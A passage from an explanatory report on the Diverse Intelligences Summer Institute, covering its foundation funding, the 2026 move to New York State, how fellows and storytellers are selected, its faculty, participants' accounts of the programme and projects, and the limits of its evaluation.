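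DISI's main support now came from JTF. The credits of Many Minds, the institute's podcast, had once listed a TWCF grant to UCLA, but by 2025 they listed a JTF grant to Indiana University. JTF therefore probably made the grant after the directors' move, in time for the 2024 or 2025 edition, although it could have awarded it earlier and transferred it. The amount and exact dates are unclear.

The John Templeton Foundation describes three activities under the grant. The first is the institute itself, to be held for three weeks each year at St Andrews with GRCDI, for 40 academics and five storytellers. TWCF's 2018 plan had the same numbers but was for a month-long institute. The organisers would again measure each year how well the institute encouraged collaboration between disciplines, and would ask participants what they thought of the faculty and activities.

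The second activity is to fund research that begins at DISI. Small pilot grants would pay for early data collection, access to an archive or computing time, for example. Larger project grants would help the most promising teams finish and publish their work, which they would present at a later DISI. DISI had offered its alumni "funding opportunities" since at least 2021, but the new plan was more definite. It addressed a weakness of summer institutes, where a team can have a good idea in July and then go home to different countries with no money to pursue it.

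The third activity is to secure the community's future. It includes the podcast, which JTF expected every two weeks, as well as "pitch materials" and an event where potential funders could meet leading researchers. The stated aim was to find others who would share the cost of DISI and support further research. This was a sensible precaution, since two sister foundations had provided nearly all of DISI's known funding.

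TWCF's 2018 grant covered the Summit, the Synthesis Prizes and research on the field's own development, but JTF's description includes none of them. GRCDI had taken over the Summit. Some of the subject matter of the research on the field may have continued in Foster's own work, for which TWCF awarded Indiana University $1,157,767 from August 2025 to August 2027. That grant, listed in TWCF's *Building Diverse Intelligences through Compositionality and Mechanism Design*, concerns systems made of many interacting parts, such as institutions made of people. It was not for DISI, but it meant one of DISI's directors still had substantial support from the original funder.

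JTF's interest in the subject was growing as TWCF's declined. According to Arizona State University's *John Templeton Foundation Grant Program*, JTF planned to award more than $60 million from 2026 for work on intelligence across its six funding areas. This "Intelligence Venture" would cover whether anything about human intelligence is unique and whether intelligence might be "written into the fabric of reality itself". The $60 million is more than twenty times what TWCF gave the three hubs. The venture's questions are very close to those DISI has asked since 2018, but it is unclear whether DISI will receive any of the money.

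### 2026: the Finger Lakes

Both funders had named St Andrews as DISI's home, TWCF as recently as October 2025. The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute (2026) then announced that the 2026 institute would run from 21 June to 11 July at Hobart and William Smith Colleges, a small liberal arts institution in the Finger Lakes region of New York State. It would be the first edition held in person outside Scotland.

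Neither the organisers nor the two foundations have publicly explained the change. In its announcement, TWCF did not specify which years GRCDI would host, so the plan may have allowed for a summer elsewhere. JTF described an annual institute at St Andrews, which is harder to reconcile with the move.

The move to New York State meant a shorter and probably cheaper journey for applicants at American institutions, where about half of the 2021 fellows were based, and a longer one for Europeans. As before, the announcement invited fellows and storytellers from the same range of sciences and arts.

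No published account of the New York edition has been found, so it is uncertain who attended or what they worked on. In late August, more than six weeks after the closing date, DISI's home page still advertised the 2026 edition and had no dates or venue for 2027.

The Summit's plans are firmer. The Global Research Centre for Diverse Intelligences' *Save The Date* announced that it would "return to St Andrews" from 6 to 8 August 2027. In 2025 the Centre had called the Summit an annual event, so "return" suggests that St Andrews had no Summit in 2026. If DISI keeps to its usual dates in June and July, it will end before the 2027 Summit, and fellows could go straight from one to the other only if DISI also returns to Scotland.

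## How participants and faculty are chosen, and what they do

DISI's organisers still recruit much as they did for the pilot, though the venue and main funder have changed. Each year they circulate an open call, mostly through academic mailing lists, and choose a few dozen fellows and a smaller group of storytellers. They also invite established researchers to lecture.

### Applying

Applicants choose between two tracks, one for fellows and one for storytellers. The fellows' track was at first for graduate students and postdocs. The organisers opened it to early-career faculty in 2019 and to industry researchers in 2020. The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute's *Join Our Community* (2026) lists seven fields for fellows, from biology to sociology, but the institute also accepts applicants from other fields. Fellows must want to do collaborative research on intelligence "broadly construed".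 Storytellers can work in any medium, including theatre, dance and podcasting.

The organisers have described the people they want in almost the same words since the beginning. In December 2017, Cartmill asked for creative, open-minded participants who wanted to "take intellectual risks and break down disciplinary barriers", and the phrase was still in the call for 2025. In 2022 she told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that DISI was for people who were already accomplished in their own disciplines but had a "hunger" to explore others. Accomplishment is much easier to judge from an application than this hunger, since anyone applying to an interdisciplinary institute will say they are open-minded.

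In its call for 2025, the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute asked applicants to mention any connection between their work and that year's focus. A connection may help a few applicants, but it is not required for admission.

DISI starts reading applications on a set date and, in recent years, has continued until every place is filled. This favours people who apply early, but latecomers can still get in. Amelia Lee Doğan, who worked on human-computer interaction, attended in 2025 and described the experience soon afterwards in *Wait?*, a University of Washington blog post. Doğan had no firm summer plans, saw an email saying that DISI had extended its deadline, and applied without knowing anyone who had been. Doğan had recently published a paper comparing how environmental advocates and developers of AI for sustainability think about such work, which fitted that year's focus on AI and the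 natural world.

Others had closer ties to the institute. Rachel Bristol, a 2018 participant, worked in Federico Rossano's laboratory in San Diego, and Jennie Christopher, a 2019 fellow, worked in Heidi Lyn's laboratory at the University of South Alabama. Rossano and Lyn are both on DISI's faculty list, but it is unclear whether either was connected with DISI when their students applied. Such ties are expected when organisers ask colleagues to forward a call to talented people they know, and are not evidence that anyone received special treatment.

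The calls and the application page do not include the application questions, the names of the people who make the decisions, or the number of applicants, so DISI's acceptance rate is unknown. The application for the pilot probably asked for a project idea, because before the pilot DISI asked those it had admitted for one "now that you've had a few months to ruminate on this".

### Places and costs

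The pilot group was slightly smaller than the 40 to 45 people Cartmill had expected. Later groups have usually been larger than the 40 fellows and five storytellers planned in the grants. Doğan estimated that about fifty fellows attended in 2025, and the organisers have listed more than five storytellers in every year for which a list is available.

The terms below come from the calls circulated by Cartmill, the ECOM Research Group, OMCAN, AAPA and, for the last two years, the institute itself.

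| | Review of applications | What DISI paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | From 1 February | Full funding |
| 2019 | Main deadline 15 February; rolling for storytellers and alumni | Described as "funded", without details |
| 2020 | From 1 March | Funding for everyone admitted |
| 2021 | From 12 April | Funding for everyone admitted |
| 2024 | From 1 March until full | Lodging and most meals; some travel scholarships |
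| 2025 | From 1 March until full | Lodging, breakfasts and dinners; some travel scholarships |

By 2025 a fellow without a scholarship had to find money for lunches and, more importantly, for travel to Scotland. A postdoc with a research budget could reasonably ask a university to pay, but a freelance artist may have no university or employer to ask. Doğan received a travel grant and said it made the trip possible.

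The 2026 application page has no information about costs, so it is unclear whether DISI changed its terms when it moved to New York State.

### The staff and the faculty

A small staff runs DISI with Cartmill and Foster. Stephanie Meredith administered the pilot. Kensy Cooperrider was associate director by the time of the 2019 call and later took charge of content and outreach, including the podcast.

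Hilda Loury was in the first group of participants and later joined the staff. In 2018 she was a master's student and instructor in philosophy at San Francisco State University, working on aesthetics, cognitive science and feminist philosophy. By 2021 she was DISI's associate director of operations. Amanda McAlpin-Costa was on the administrative team by the summer of 2023, and the following year's call listed her as associate director of administration.

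The faculty is much larger. In the spring of 2021 the organisers put it at more than 60 people. The institute's current list has about 135, not counting the directors and Cooperrider. They include Irene Pepperberg, known for her work with parrots; Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley; Sophie Page, a historian at University College London; and Thomas Doctor, of Kathmandu University's Centre for Buddhist Studies. Only a handful work in industry, mostly at Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

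The organisers have not explained how they choose whom to invite, but the list reflects the directors' own connections. Besides the large St Andrews group, it includes several of their former colleagues at UCLA and some of their present ones at Indiana. At least five others are at the Santa Fe Institute, where Foster is an external professor. The list also includes Luke Rendell, the biologist who received Cartmill's first email about DISI, and Pranab Das, who directed the foundation's initiative. Inviting people through connections is an easy way to find good speakers who will get on with one another, but it is less likely to find lecturers who think the whole idea of "diverse intelligences" is mistaken.

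Former participants have also joined the faculty. Besides the four from the pilot, they include Mark Ho, a 2019 fellow who studies how people make decisions around others, and Sofia Forss, a 2021 fellow who studies curiosity in apes and meerkats.

Because the list has no dates, it is difficult to work out who taught in which year. A few cases are clear or nearly so:

- **2019:** ECOM Research Group announced that its director would be on the faculty. This was Dorit Bar-On, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut.
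- **2022:** Phil Ford, a music scholar at Indiana, and JF Martel, a writer and filmmaker, are the hosts of Weird Studies. They were at DISI that summer and are on the faculty list, so they probably taught then.
- **2023:** Paul Fletcher, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, lectured on psychosis and shared reality. Zoë Sadokierski, a designer at the University of Technology Sydney, lectured on showing the cultural side of conservation science through images.
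- **2025:** Doğan did not name the lecturers but described some of their topics. Judith Fan of Stanford probably gave the lecture on drawing as a tool for thinking, and Rossano the one on dogs that press buttons to communicate.

### Three weeks in St Andrews

The first participants stayed in McIntosh Hall, a university residence. *Logistics*, a page of practical advice for them, said that some days would be long and that there was no dress code. They needed smarter clothes only for a dinner or two with the faculty and researchers funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

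The fullest public account of what happens at DISI is by Favour Borokini, a Nigerian doctoral student who attended in 2023. She was studying the possible benefits and problems of digital avatars for African women. She describes a typical day as having two ninety-minute lectures, two short breaks and a longer break for lunch. Besides Fletcher's and Sadokierski's talks, she heard lectures on brain evolution in foxes and dogs and on extraterrestrial intelligence.

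Two years later, Doğan described a programme that ran from nine to five almost every day, with optional seminars to supplement the lectures. Some lectures were far outside Doğan's field, including one on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Doğan had hardly thought about it since the early years of university, and found that the institute pushed participants well beyond their academic comfort zone. The directors more or less intended this, though it is unclear how much anyone can learn from a single lecture so far from their own field.

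Fellows also learned from one another. Doğan met people who ordered wooden testing equipment for studies with babies, sat in zoos with bonobos or went into the field to record bats. Borokini was startled to learn that two people she had been chatting with, one at dinner and one on the way to St Andrews, were faculty members.

Outside the lectures, Borokini's group visited a zoo, an aquarium and a botanical garden, and the storytellers performed dance, music and literature at a salon. She thought the three weeks would have been dreary without the storytellers. One evening, she joined an expedition to listen to bats, where participants wore blindfolds while their partners led them through the dark by touch.

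Boris Oicherman, an engineer and museum curator on the storyteller track in 2020, suspected that artists were the only Western professionals who could attach their work to any other practice. He hoped that art could connect the disciplines and perhaps one day do away with them. Abeer Hoque, the novelist who attended in 2019, offered to contribute poems, prose or photographs to a project that somebody else had proposed.

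Borokini's main criticism was that DISI put too little emphasis on ethics. She had worked in technology ethics and policy, and she often wanted to question the sources and effects of what she heard. In a session on the invisibility of technology, she was "extremely disturbed" by the idea that good technology should go unnoticed. She argued that an invisible tool may be efficient, but that surveillance is efficient in the same way.

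Another session was about why "high-risk, high-return" research was in decline, and Borokini felt that it dealt mainly with the sciences. Participants pointed out that the social sciences, arts and humanities had lost funding because people regarded them as low-risk and low-return. She found this ironic, because careers in those fields had become precarious enough to be high-risk.

This is one person's view of one summer, and she also describes a heated conversation about eugenics and about whether the public can trust scientists who avoid certain research, or withhold sensitive findings, on ethical grounds. The faculty list includes people who work on ethical questions, such as Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI ethics, and Meghan Barrett, who directs a society for research on insect welfare. But the complaint was that ethics got too little emphasis, and that could easily happen. None of DISI's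 three themes is about how people ought to treat other minds or use artificial ones, so discussion of ethics depends on someone raising it.

As she got to know the others, she warmed to their research and noticed "unethical twists" in her own perspective. She had also worried that she did not belong, because AI was no longer central to her work. Sofiia Rappe, a fellow in philosophy and linguistics, helped her see that wanting to change shape, as people do with avatars, could be a form of intelligence.

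### From pitch to project

Jonathan Bowen, a philosopher in the 2019 group, gave a good reason for including projects in the programme. Questions in cognitive science often seemed to him to need more expertise than one person could have, and he hoped that a group could have enough. In his entry on the institute's list, he proposed a theory of communication based on what an environment allows an animal to do, and said he could not develop it without someone who knew the research on animal behaviour.

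Other participants mainly offered a skill. Rob Voigt, a Stanford computational linguist on the institute's 2018 list, was most excited about being "the computational person" on a project unrelated to his usual research.

In 2023, each participant had to join at least one project and could officially join up to two, though some unofficial extra projects were possible. Participants pitched their ideas over two afternoons in the first week. Borokini took on two projects. The first used story completion, a research method in which people continue a short fictional opening from a stranger's point of view, which makes sensitive subjects easier for them to discuss. She wanted to learn about the other participants' hopes and fears. In many of their stories, the sea covered St Andrews by 2073, which she took as a sign of how attached they had become to the town.

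For the second project, Borokini worked with Antoine Bertin and Matthew Henderson on a podcast in which artists and researchers explain their work, and the Earth, to a curious alien on a planet shaped like a flying turtle. The team interviewed six participants and presented an audio trailer on the last day. She later linked to the trailer from her account, so this project did produce a small finished work that the public could hear.

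Doğan's team of six had less time. Teams did these "sprint" projects towards the end of the institute. Doğan's team combined fairytales, wolves and natural language processing (the use of computers to analyse text). Doğan said the group had "managed to put together some sort of project" but did not describe a result.

Longer projects are harder to follow. It is unclear whether Sara Niksic finished her piece of music or Oscar Sharp his paper on intelligence. Les James, who attended as a storyteller in 2019 and returned for the next two editions, told the institute in 2021 that it had led to a continuing body of writing, which James called a "theopoetics of science", or creative science writing. Continuing work like this may be a more typical benefit than a joint publication, but it is much harder to count.

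### Measuring the results

The directors promised both funders that they would measure DISI's effects every year, but the annual results do not appear to be public. Borokini wrote that the staff constantly asked for feedback in 2023 and were open about what they had changed since the previous year.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation also paid for an evaluation of its whole Diverse Intelligences initiative. The foundation's *Measurement, evaluation, learning, and increasing impact in TWCF’s Diverse Intelligences initiative* describes a $260,000 grant to Worldview Studio, a collective of scientists, designers and media producers, for work from July 2022 to December 2023. The foundation had spent slightly less on the DISI pilot.

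Only part of the evaluation concerned DISI. The team was to assess the academic effects of the initiative's grants, their influence outside universities, and the effect of the summer institutes on graduate students and postdocs. It would also study how the foundation had brought the community together and chosen its research priorities. The plan for DISI did not mention storytellers or early-career faculty, whose experience might have been very different from a student's.

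The foundation's description of the grant includes no findings, and Worldview Studio's results do not appear to be public. Even good results for the initiative would reveal little about DISI, because the initiative's research grants could have led to the same publications without a summer institute.

The evaluators were also close to the people they were evaluating. Brie Linkenhoker, who led the team, was helping the organisers publicise the community's work at the 2023 Summit while the evaluation was under way. This closeness probably made it easier for the team to collect candid stories from grantees, which was one of its tasks, but it made the evaluation less independent.

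DISI chooses people who already want to work across disciplines. Many of them would have found collaborators anyway, so counting their joint papers would overstate the institute's effect. A better test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The organisers should be able to do this if they kept the applications.
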